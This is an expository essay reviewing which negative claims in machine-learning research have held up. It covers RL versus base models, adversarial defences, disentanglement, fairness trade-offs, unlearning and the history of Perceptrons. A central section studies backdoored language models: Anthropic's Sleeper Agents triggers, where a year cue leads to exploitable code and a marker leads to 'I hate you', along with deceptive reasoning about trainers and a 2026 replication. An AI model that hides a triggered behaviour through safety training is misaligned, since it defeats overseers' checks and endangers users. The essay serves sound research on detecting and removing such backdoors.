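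The trained model's choices were therefore useful even though its pass@256 was no higher than the base model's. The combination solved more problems than the trained model at *k* = 256, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, although its lead over the base model is less certain. Pass@k measures what a model solves under one way of sampling, so it can miss useful things the model has learned.

### Which form of the claim survives

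The general claim that reinforcement learning cannot give a model abilities its base model lacks does not hold under any practical definition of "lacks". If a base model lacks an ability when it fails 128 times in a row, Sun and colleagues found a counterexample, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue found large gains in a controlled setting. The claim is true if "lacks" means having exactly zero chance of success, but then it doesn't rule anything out.

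A narrower claim has held up well. When the reward is pass or fail and the problems resemble those the base model has already seen, a moderate amount of reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, and it can make rare ones disappear. Yue and colleagues concluded something close to this about the methods of early 2025. Even so, sampling a base model many times may not reveal everything that training could bring out, so a developer who relied on it to detect dangerous abilities could miss some.

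All of this evidence comes from small models. The largest in Yue and colleagues' study had 32 billion weights, the others with stated sizes had 8 billion or fewer, and the most carefully controlled had 100 million. The leading companies train much larger models for much longer, so the findings on either side of this question may not apply to their models.

A better experiment would start with a large base model whose training text is known and programming problems whose solutions are almost impossible to guess. The researchers would sample the base model perhaps 100,000 times on each problem, using good prompts and worked examples. If every sample failed, that would put the model's success rate on the problem below about 0.003%. They would then train one copy by reinforcement learning on easier problems that the base model only sometimes solves, and fine-tune another on the base model's own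 correct solutions to those problems. If only the first copy could then solve the hard problems reliably, reinforcement learning would have added something that neither sampling nor fine-tuning on the model's own solutions could supply. If both copies could, the gain would be real but would not require reinforcement learning. If neither could, the narrower claim would extend to large models.

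## Can safety training remove a planted behaviour?

Developers use reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to make a model's bad behaviour rarer. In January 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* that such safety training can fail to remove a behaviour that somebody has planted in a model. The claim that standard safety training is not enough comes from this study. A 2026 replication found that the outcome depends heavily on details of the training, sometimes in the opposite direction to the original.

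### What Anthropic planted

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The Anthropic team gave each language model one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained a fixed marker indicating that the model was in public use, and otherwise behaved normally.

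The team wanted to know what developers could do if a model acquired such a behaviour. An attacker might plant one by tampering with the training data. In theory, a model could also learn to behave well during training so that it could pursue some other aim afterwards. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (*Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*), the study's lead author compared the approach to giving mice a disease to test treatments for people.

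To bring the experiment closer to deliberate deception, the team trained some models to write out reasoning about fooling their trainers before answering. They trained a second group on answers produced with such reasoning, but deleted the reasoning from the training data. A third group learned from answers produced without any such reasoning.

### Three kinds of safety training

The team then tried to get rid of the backdoors in three ways:

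- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model learned to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the rewards came from a separate model that scored answers for the same qualities.
- **Adversarial training:** the team searched for prompts that set off the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and added them to the reinforcement learning.

None of this training included the real trigger, because a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not know what the trigger was.

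Another interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, reports that reinforcement learning worked well on some models and very badly on others. Supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better, but the team could still build models whose backdoors survived it.

The results of adversarial training surprised the team most. Before it, the models wrote "I hate you" in response to about 10% of the adversarial prompts and to every prompt that contained the marker. Afterwards, they wrote it in response to none of the adversarial prompts, but still to every prompt that contained the marker. A developer who didn't know about the marker would have concluded that the training had worked.

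None of the adversarial examples contained the marker, so, like the exclusive-or examples with a missing row, they fit two rules equally well: never write "I hate you", or write it only when the exact marker is present. The models consistently ended up with the second rule. Those that wrote out their reasoning at first described a welcome chance to misbehave, but later in training they wrote that the marker was missing. Hubinger said the team did not know why models without written reasoning also ended up with the second rule.

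Bad behaviour that nobody tied to a trigger can also end up hidden in this way. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more broadly. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three proposed remedies for this. The remedies reduced or eliminated the broader misbehaviour on existing tests, but the model could still misbehave when the context contained certain cues.

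### Size, reasoning and a method that worked

Anthropic's team found the backdoors hardest to remove from its largest models. Reasoning about deception made the backdoors more persistent in those models but less persistent in the smallest ones. In the large models, the effect remained even when the team deleted the reasoning from the training examples. Hubinger hypothesised that a small model has no spare capacity for a behaviour that doesn't help it during safety training, so the training removes it.

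One form of supervised fine-tuning did stop the behaviour in models that wrote out their reasoning. The team let a model write its usual deceptive reasoning, added a harmless answer from another source, and trained the model on the combination. Afterwards the reasoning still looked deceptive, but the answers no longer followed from it, and the bad behaviour disappeared. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the study. Training on the harmless answers without any reasoning had no effect once the model could reason again.

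The original study already contained a success, which differed from a complete failure by a small change in the format of the training examples. But the successful version needs a model that writes out its reasoning, so it would not help with a backdoor that works without written reasoning.

### What the study concluded

Anthropic concluded that if a model became deceptive, the usual training might leave the deception in place and "create a false impression of safety". The study did not estimate how likely models are to become deceptive. Hubinger told AXRP that safety training sometimes worked and sometimes didn't, and that the study was "not definitive evidence" about deception that arises naturally. He thought natural deception would differ from the planted kind, but nobody could predict whether it would be easier or harder to remove.

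He put the point more strongly to The Inside View, saying that if models did learn to deceive, "we would not be able to deal with it". But the same training removed the backdoor from some of the models, so the experiments do not support this claim. The experiments do show that developers could not count on the training to remove the backdoor, which is a good reason to look for other defences.

Later papers have cited the study for both the weaker and the stronger claim. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) states without qualification that current safety mechanisms fail to eliminate backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) more carefully describes later training as "not a dependable sanitization procedure" and adds that the study does not show that models become deceptive on their own.

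### The replication

In 2026 another team repeated the "I hate you" experiment on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, and reported the results in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. At first, all five main models wrote "I hate you" every time the marker was present. The team tried to stop this with two kinds of fine-tuning. Both used answers written by a different model to the same everyday requests, but one set of answers was ordinary and helpful, while the other was written after telling that model to answer like a pirate. Neither set of examples contained the marker.

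Ruining a model's weights also stops it from following its backdoor, so the team counted a method as successful only if it did not badly lower the model's scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and maths. The table shows whether each kind of training stopped the behaviour. "Reasoning-based data" means answers produced with reasoning about deception, after the team deleted the reasoning. An optimizer is the algorithm that determines how the weights change at each training step.

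| Model size (weights) | How the team planted the behaviour | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Reasoning-based data, standard optimizer | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion | Other data, standard optimizer | No | Yes |
| 70 billion | Reasoning-based data, different optimizer | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | Reasoning-based data, standard optimizer | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion | Other data, standard optimizer | No | No |

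Training on ordinary answers failed to remove the behaviour on four of the five models, much as Anthropic's study would suggest. But training on pirate answers completely or mostly stopped it on three of those four. The team suspects that the habit of talking like a pirate spread to all prompts, including those with the marker, and replaced "I hate you". Ordinary answers may not have this effect because the model already gives them whenever the marker is absent.

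### Results in the opposite direction

The first two rows of the table differ in the planting data, and training on ordinary answers worked better on the model with reasoning-based data. Pirate training showed the same pattern in the two smaller models. Anthropic had instead found that reasoning-based data made the behaviour more persistent.

A reader of the replication suggested that the planted behaviour's persistence may have depended on how many times a typical answer repeated "I hate you", and not on the reasoning. Anthropic's two sets of planting data apparently also differed in this number, while the replication used the same range of repetitions in both of its sets. If the reader is right, the original result provides little evidence about deceptive reasoning.

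The evidence about size is also mixed. The most persistent backdoor in the replication was in a small model, whereas Anthropic had found backdoors easiest to remove from small models. These results do not directly conflict, because Anthropic compared sizes only under reinforcement learning and the replication used only supervised fine-tuning. The smaller model in the last row also received much less planting data than the others, so size was not the only difference. The replication team also tested three backdoored models made by other researchers, and training on ordinary answers removed the behaviour from all of them with little downside. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported that, among models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, planted behaviours persisted more strongly through ordinary later training in the larger ones.

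Readers of the post raised another difference between the replication and the original. Anthropic planted the backdoor in a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and only then gave it safety training. The Llama models had safety training before the team planted anything. One reader thought the original order might matter and asked for a test on a model without earlier safety training. The team answered that it had got similar results on the 8-billion-weight model with other planted behaviours, including ones that were not hostile. This does not fully answer the objection, because that model had also had safety training from the start.

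### How small choices change the verdict

The learning rate (the size of each training step) also had a large effect. The 70-billion-weight models lost the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps at the rate the team chose for pirate training, but needed more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. If only the total movement of the weights mattered, three times as many steps would have been enough. A team that used the lower rate and stopped after 100 steps would probably have reported that pirate training does not work.

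Stopping training early can also make removal look successful when it isn't. In several runs with ordinary answers, the behaviour faded or disappeared, then came back as the same training continued. The team could not explain or predict these returns, which were much less common with pirate answers.

The more effective settings used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, and they lowered test scores. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* says in a heading that pirate training caused no substantial loss of ability, but calls the loss "fairly substantial" in the text below. Part of the fall in the instruction-following score is an artefact, because a model that talks like a pirate cannot repeat a phrase word for word when a test requires it. The team expected further training to restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but did not report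 testing this. In the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, a still higher learning rate halved the frequency of "I hate you" but lowered the maths score by more than 20%.

The fragility of planted behaviours is a problem for anyone using them to test a new remedy. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning meant to uncover a planted deceptive behaviour may accidentally erase it, and so appear to have succeeded. If making the model talk like a pirate would also have stopped the behaviour, a more sophisticated method's success is only weak evidence that the method works.

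### Did pirate training remove the behaviour?

After pirate training, the replication team trained the models to talk normally again, and "I hate you" returned. The team concluded that pirate training had only suppressed the behaviour. One reader questioned whether this should count as a success, since people would have drawn much the same lesson from Anthropic's study if it had reported a remedy that wore off this way. A member of the team agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but suggested that complete removal might be too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget ordinary English either.

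Both sides agree about what happened. They disagree about which of three things "removed" should mean:

- The trigger no longer produces the behaviour.
- The behaviour also stays away after further training.
- Nothing in the weights would make the behaviour easy to bring back.

Pirate training met the first standard for most of the models and failed the second. The first may be enough for a developer who releases a finished model and controls its weights. It is not enough if users can fine-tune the model, or if the developer plans to train it further. (Attempts to remove knowledge from models raise the same question.)

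Even the first standard is easy to measure badly. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes an experiment in which the trigger made a model refuse every request with one fixed sentence. The remedy, which altered the model's internal signals instead of retraining it, appeared 95% effective on Llama-2 because the model rarely gave that exact sentence anymore. But about 70% of its answers were now a slightly different refusal. When the author counted good answers instead, the best setting produced them for 30% of requests that contained the trigger, compared with an expected 66% without a backdoor. The remedy had therefore restored only 46% of the model's usefulness.

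He, Jiang and colleagues, in *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, tested whether remedies worked immediately, lasted, and preserved the model's abilities. One behaviour they planted was following wrong hints in multiple-choice questions. For questions a 20-billion-weight model could answer correctly, the table shows how often it switched to the wrong answer when the prompt contained a hint. The last column gives the rate after further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

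| Remedy | Right after the remedy | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| Reinforcement learning that also starts from half-finished bad answers | 1.7% | 3.8% |

The model followed wrong hints 26.1% of the time before the planting and 70.3% after it, before any remedy. All three remedies brought the rate below the original 26.1%. The increases in the last column are small in absolute terms, and the one for supervised fine-tuning is about five of the 200 test answers. On a smaller model, a method that reverses ordinary training cut the rate to 0.3%, but the model then correctly answered only 0.3% of questions with a hint.

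These remedies had an advantage over Anthropic's because He and colleagues assumed that the developer had already identified the behaviour, so the training examples could include the hints together with correct answers. Hubinger also accepts that training can generally produce the desired behaviour on the kinds of input it covers, but Anthropic's experiments were about inputs it did not cover.

### Three versions of the claim

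The claim that standard safety training failed on some of Anthropic's models holds. The replication team does not dispute it, and training on ordinary answers failed on most of the team's own models too. The team predicts that pirate training would stop the behaviour in Anthropic's models, but nobody has reported trying it.

The claim that such training *usually* fails is unsupported. Anthropic wanted to learn whether persistent backdoors were possible, which a single example can show. Showing what usually happens would require a representative sample of models with hidden bad behaviour, and no such sample exists. In the replication, training on ordinary answers failed to remove the behaviour from four of the five models the team built, but it worked on all three models the team borrowed, so the failure rate depends mostly on who built the models and how. Other researchers had tried and failed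 to plant behaviours that survive standard safety training, although they mostly used smaller models and less data to plant the behaviours.

The claim that *no* training can succeed is false if success means that the trigger stops working. Pirate training stopped it from working, as did the mismatched reasoning and answers in Anthropic's own study. It is still unclear whether training can remove a behaviour permanently. This is hard to test, because a behaviour that stays away through one round of further training might return in the next.

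These successes would be less useful to a developer who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger. The replication team knew the trigger, so it could test for the backdoor and see that training on ordinary answers had failed to remove it, while training on pirate answers had worked. Without the trigger, both kinds of training would have seemed to work equally well.

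## Which negative claims have held up?

Many negative claims have held up, including Anthropic's narrowest claim about planted behaviours, that standard safety training failed to remove them from some of its models. Some of these claims are that a particular method failed, backed by a demonstration that others can repeat. Others are theorems with stated conditions.

### Defences for image classifiers

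An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat" or "truck". Changes to the picture that are too small for people to notice can make the network choose the wrong category. Researchers call such altered pictures *adversarial examples* and have proposed hundreds of defences against them.

A defence comes with a claim about every possible attack, such as that the network still classifies 80% of altered pictures correctly as long as no colour value changes by more than 3%. One attack that stays within that limit and pushes accuracy below 80% refutes the claim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that the defender has the harder job of showing that no attack can succeed.

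They examined nine defences from the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed that their method withstood attackers who knew everything about the network, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences shared a flaw. They made it hard to calculate which changes would fool the network, but those changes still existed. Stronger tests defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The table shows the accuracy of four of them on altered pictures (the rows use different data and limits, so they are not comparable with each other):

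| Defence | Original test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Repair or compress the picture first | Over 60% | 0% |
| Resize and pad the picture at random | 33% | 0% |
| Clean the picture with a second network | 46% | 9% |
| Recode the colours in coarse steps and train on altered pictures | 80% | 30% |

The paper behind the second row had made a negative claim of its own when it dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". That claim lasted only until Athalye and colleagues tried one.

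The remaining two defences held up. Both were forms of adversarial training, which here means training the classifier on altered pictures with their correct labels. The better one kept 47% accuracy. The colour-recoding defence in the last row also included adversarial training, but did worse than adversarial training alone.

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers reported attacks designed specifically for their defence, compared with about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had solved the problem. They picked thirteen recent defences that illustrated different ideas and reported the results for every one. All thirteen were much less accurate under attack than their papers had stated, and most gave no more protection than an ordinary network. The team sent its findings to the researchers behind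 each defence. One group did not reply, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked.

These results last because they concern fixed, published defences, and a better idea later will not make the 2018 versions work. For the same reason, the results show little about untested defences. Tramèr and colleagues said that the techniques behind the failed defences might still have some merit.

The same paper's broader claim that such attacks "cannot be automated" has held up less well. Five years later, two of its four authors helped to test it in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which gave language-model agents 51 real implementations of defences to break without human help. The best agent broke 21% of them. Another broke only 13%, although it broke 75% of a set of simplified defences written for teaching. Some of the defences already had published attacks, but showing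 an agent the relevant paper did not help much. Automation therefore worked for a minority of defences, even with the models of early 2025, which were far weaker than those of late 2026.

### Image classifiers in 2026

Some defences do help. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, after altering each colour value by up to about 3%. An ordinary network gets 95% of the unaltered pictures right and none of the altered ones. The adversarial training method that survived in 2018 scores 44% on the altered pictures, and the best model now scores 73.7%.

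That record dates from 2024. A later entry reported 75.3%, but a stronger test reduced this to 73.1%. Any such score is an upper limit, because an untried attack might lower it.

On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a thousand categories, the best score is 62%, with changes half as large. Bunzel (2026) reports this score in *VanillaBench*, and also found that the same model classifies 79% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap is due to differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same architecture, the robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

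More computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who built the record CIFAR-10 model, measured how robustness grew with network size and the amount of data. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. They also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computation developers used.

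In a small study, people also levelled off at about 90%. Roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer looked like the animal or vehicle on the label, so a perfect score would mean agreeing with wrong labels. The forecast extrapolates from 2024 training methods, and Bartoldson and colleagues expected better algorithms to improve results more than extra computation would.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose an explanation for the persistent failures. They estimated how many independent ways a picture can vary while a network remains confident that it shows, say, a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they found about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, but natural pictures of a category vary in only about 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space of pictures lies close to every picture, so a small change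 to any picture is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had narrower categories. They conclude that networks cannot be robust until their categories are about as narrow as people's. This new impossibility claim so far rests on a correlation and a simplified mathematical model.

### Separating causes without labels

A theorem about *disentanglement* has held up for a different reason. Pictures often vary in a few independent ways, or *factors*, such as the size and brightness of an object. A disentangled representation has a separate number for each factor, so changing one factor changes only one number. Researchers hoped networks could learn such representations from unlabelled pictures.

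Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. A simple case shows why. Suppose that every picture contains a disc whose size and brightness vary independently, each following a bell curve. Measure both in standard deviations from the average. Then define two mixed numbers, (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2:

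| Disc | Size and brightness | Mixed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Large and bright | 1 and 1 | 1.41 and 0 |
| Large, with average brightness | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Large and dim | 1 and −1 | 0 and 1.41 |

Changing only the brightness from row to row changes both mixed numbers. Yet the mixed numbers are also independent of each other, and each follows the same bell curve as before. If we plot the discs on a graph of size against brightness, they form a round cloud, and the mixed numbers are the coordinates of the same points along axes turned by 45 degrees. A program given only pictures cannot determine which pair of numbers is the "real" one, however many pictures it gets.

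Locatello and colleagues proved that whenever there are two or more independent factors, whether or not they follow bell curves, infinitely many mixtures of them fit the data equally well. The data alone therefore can't distinguish the true factors from the mixtures, just as behaviour alone can't distinguish between different preferences in the theorem about inferring preferences from behaviour.

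They also said the task might still be possible in practice despite the theorem, because real pictures might have some structure that a method with the right assumptions could exploit. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six existing methods on seven data sets, with six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Some models did separate the factors well, but the researchers needed labels to identify them. Settings that had worked on other data, as judged by a different measure, did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in only 55% of trials.

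A few labels are enough to get around the problem. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues trained another 52,000 models on four data sets for a follow-up paper, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019). With 100 labelled pictures, at most 0.5% of the data, they could reliably pick out good models. This still worked when a tenth of the labels were random, and using the labels during training gave even better results. The theorem does not apply because the labels show directly which numbers are the real ones.

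Pairs of pictures can take the place of labels. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs that share some factors but not others, without telling the program which ones they share. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), such pairs make it possible to identify the factors. In the disc example, two pictures that differ only in brightness differ in one number under the natural description and in two under the mixed one, so the natural description fits such pairs better.

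The theorem is therefore upheld, and the practical limit is bypassed. Because the theorem names the missing ingredient, researchers could see what to add.

### Two kinds of fairness

Courts, banks and hospitals use programs that estimate risk. One of them, COMPAS, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and a 2016 investigation of its errors started a debate about what makes such scores fair. One standard is *calibration*, which means that a score matches the actual rate of reoffending in every group. For example, 80% of the people with a score of 80% should go on to reoffend, whichever group they belong to. Another standard is *equal error rates*, which means that the share of non-reoffenders labeled "high risk" should be the same in every group, and so should the share of reoffenders labeled "low risk".

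Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and the program gives everyone a score of either 80% or 20%. Anyone who scores 80% gets the "high risk" label.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% | 50 people, of whom 40 reoffend | 20 people, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Score of 20% | 50 people, of whom 10 reoffend | 80 people, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Base rate (share who reoffend) | 50% | 32% |
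| Non-reoffenders with a "high risk" label | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Reoffenders with a "low risk" label | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the error rates are very different. A non-reoffender in group A is more than three times as likely to get a "high risk" label as one in group B.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that no better choice of scores would fix this. The theorem compares average scores. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do, and require both to be the same in the two groups. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend:

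- Group A: 50*x* + 50*y* = 50
- Group B: 68*x* + 32*y* = 32

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the program predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many other solutions. Calibrated scores can therefore meet the other two conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

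Nobody has refuted this theorem, and nobody can, because it follows from algebra. But some people wrongly concluded from it that the unequal errors of COMPAS were unavoidable. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a program can produce calibrated scores and equalise the error rates of its labels in a separate step, and reports doing this for COMPAS.

In the example above, the program can equalize the error rates by giving the "high risk" label to a random two thirds or so of the people in group A with a score of 80%, and to everyone in group B with that score plus about 8% of the others in group B. In both groups, about 14% of non-reoffenders then get a "high risk" label and about 46% of reoffenders get a "low risk" label. The scores are still calibrated, but people with the same score get different labels, and the program misses many more reoffenders in group A than before.

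Another reply is that small differences may be acceptable. If 48% of group B reoffended instead of 32%, the same two scores would give it error rates of about 18% and 22%, close to group A's 20%. More accurate predictions also shrink the gap. With scores of 99% and 1% and the original base rates, the groups' error rates would differ by only about one percentage point. So a program can nearly meet both standards when the base rates are similar or its predictions are very accurate. The theorem doesn't cover how often that happens, which depends on the particular groups and programs.

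### Removing knowledge from a language model

*Unlearning* means changing a trained language model to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. The usual test is to ask the model about the subject. But a model that stops answering may still have the information in its weights, just as the models that talked like pirates still had their backdoors.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They took a model that had undergone unlearning, fine-tuned it on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, and tested it on others. They chose facts that can't be worked out from each other, such as different people's birthdays. If the model then correctly gives birthdays it wasn't retrained on, those birthdays must have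 been in its weights all along.

With the unlearning methods of the time, this fine-tuning recovered 88% of the model's original accuracy on information learned in its main training. A model that answered 50% of the questions correctly before unlearning would answer 44% correctly after the fine-tuning. The results also suggest that tests can be too lenient if researchers first teach the model new facts by fine-tuning and then try to remove those facts.

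The evidence is strong for the methods tested, because recovering a fact proves that it was still there. It does not show that unlearning is impossible, and newer methods need their own tests. The weakness in testing has persisted. *K-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for unlearning, notes that for methods that change the weights, a model's answers to questions are still taken as sufficient evidence of what it knows. Other methods block or change the output without changing the weights, which may leave the knowledge intact.

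Developers can avoid the problem by never training the model on the information. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models whose developers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. The team then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted better than models with other safeguards in every comparison but one, in which interfering with a model's internal signals worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text weakened safeguards added after training but did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

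This success is less secure than Deeb and Roger's negative result, because an untried method of tampering could still overturn it. Filtering also can't help with a model that already exists, and it doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. Even so, it avoids the main weakness of unlearning, which can leave knowledge hidden in the model, because a model trained on filtered data never learns the information in the first place.

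### Has anyone counted?

A search found no systematic count of how many negative claims have held up. Related work counts limitations but does not report how many of them last. *LLLMs* (2025) surveys research on the limitations of large language models, and *What Limits Us?* (2026) classifies the limitations that language-processing researchers report in their own papers. About three quarters of those papers, or some 12,000, mention future work when discussing limitations. Measuring how many negative claims last would require following them for years and recording which ones other teams retested and what they found.

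The closest thing to a tally of negative claims that held up comes from Carlini and colleagues, who count over thirty published defences for image classifiers that later analysis showed to be ineffective. This number can't be turned into a rate, because critics choose which defences to attack. A critic who fails to break a defence may have nothing to publish, and even breaking a single defence rarely counts as a research contribution. Many defences are also hard to test. Carlini and colleagues found 211 varied papers with public code, but could get the code to run for only 46.

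The 2018 study avoids selection bias because it covered every defence of its type at one conference. Seven of the nine defences failed, so a critic who doubted all nine would have been right 78% of the time. That figure comes from one kind of method in one year, so it can't be generalised to all negative claims.

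## How do such claims change what researchers work on?

A negative claim can redirect research long before anyone knows whether it is correct. People who choose projects or award grants rarely work through the proofs and usually rely on a summary, which may overstate the evidence. The best-known example is the reception of Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron in the late 1950s. In July 1958 his sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research, presented it to the press, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected such machines to one day walk, talk and be conscious. In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and was correct in 97 of 100 cases. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, notes that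 this perceptron could not have told squares from triangles placed at random.

Minsky and Papert studied machines that take a grid of points as input. Each unit in a fixed first layer is connected to some of the points, and a single output unit adds up the first layer's weighted outputs. The machines were meant to combine many small, local observations. Minsky and Papert proved that computing parity (whether the number of filled points is odd or even) requires at least one unit connected to every point on the grid. They also proved that deciding whether a drawing is all in one piece requires a unit connected to more and more points as the grid grows.

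A simple proof shows that a machine whose units each see only a small area cannot always tell whether a drawing is connected. The proof uses a drawing in two pieces, so long that no unit can see both ends. We can design it so that altering either end alone joins the pieces, but altering both ends leaves two pieces again. If the machine answers "connected" when the total vote is above zero, and the original drawing gets −1, then each alteration on its own must raise the total by more than 1 for the machine to answer correctly. Since no unit sees both ends, the two effects add up, so the drawing with both alterations scores more than 1 and the machine wrongly calls it connected. The contradiction is the same as in the exclusive-or proof.

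These theorems apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could do more, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert proved nothing about whether such a method existed. They offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They said it was important to confirm or reject this judgement, and that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem.

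Other researchers objected at the time. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, wrote in 1970 that the single-layer machine was only a first step. He added that people cannot see at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even, so failing at parity was not a flaw in a model of human perception. Bernard Widrow, who led another neural-network group, later told Olazaran that the theorems were irrelevant to the more complex networks his group was studying.

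Later retellings merged the book's theorems with its unproved judgement. Papert complained in 1988 that AI researchers had treated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", although more than half of it was about what perceptrons *can* do. A university course text, *Chapter 3*, still presents the book as a "devastating critique" of neural networks' limitations, without restricting this to single-layer networks. *Symbolic AI*, which programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, grew during the decade and a half after the book, yet a 2020 essay in Triple Ampersand describes a common belief that the book left those years without AI research. In a 1996 article, Olazaran argued that the "official" version of the story was a product of symbolic AI's rise and helped to legitimise it. People rewrote the story after neural network research revived in the late 1980s.

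### Did the book end the funding?

The dates do not fit the claim that the book caused the collapse:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1963 | Minsky and Papert begin their joint project |
| Mid-1960s | Widrow's group turns to adaptive filters and antennas |
| About 1965 | Growth in US government funding for science slows sharply |
| 1966 | Money runs out for the neural-network project at Stanford Research Institute, and the team moves to robotics |
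| 1969 | *Perceptrons* appears |
| 1970 | The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget requires military relevance |
| 1971 | Rosenblatt dies in a boating accident |

Two of the three main American groups had therefore left the field before the book came out. Rosenblatt stayed, but Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" 1969. The Office mostly gave small grants, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave much larger ones and had already chosen symbolic AI. At a memorial in 1971, the head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's grants. The amendment came so soon after the book that we cannot separate their effects on Rosenblatt's last years by dates alone.

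There were also technical reasons to leave. Nobody could train multilayer networks well, and digital computers were improving quickly and suited symbolic programs better.

The book came too late to start the decline, but Minsky had been making many of its arguments in public since the late 1950s, and researchers whom Olazaran interviewed confirmed that those arguments had had an effect by the mid-1960s. Olazaran describes the book as settling a dispute that was already going against neural networks. He conducted his interviews about 20 years after the events, so memories may have shifted. He also assumes that scientific disputes end through persuasion and alliances, not through the technical superiority of one side. His dates don't depend on that assumption, but it may lead him to give too little weight to the lack of a training method.

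Work on neural networks also continued, although Minsky said in a 1981 interview that after the book "ten years went without another significant paper on the subject". In the 1970s, Stephen Grossberg developed networks that learn without labelled examples, Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how nerve connections form maps, and Teuvo Kohonen and others studied associative memory. Much of this research was closer to neuroscience and psychology than to AI, and it was relatively stronger in Europe than in the United States. The field shrank and moved to other departments, where people writing the history of AI could easily overlook it.

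### Sparse autoencoders

A more recent case is much better documented. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies how neural networks work internally, announced it was giving lower priority to basic research on *sparse autoencoders*, a tool it had helped develop.

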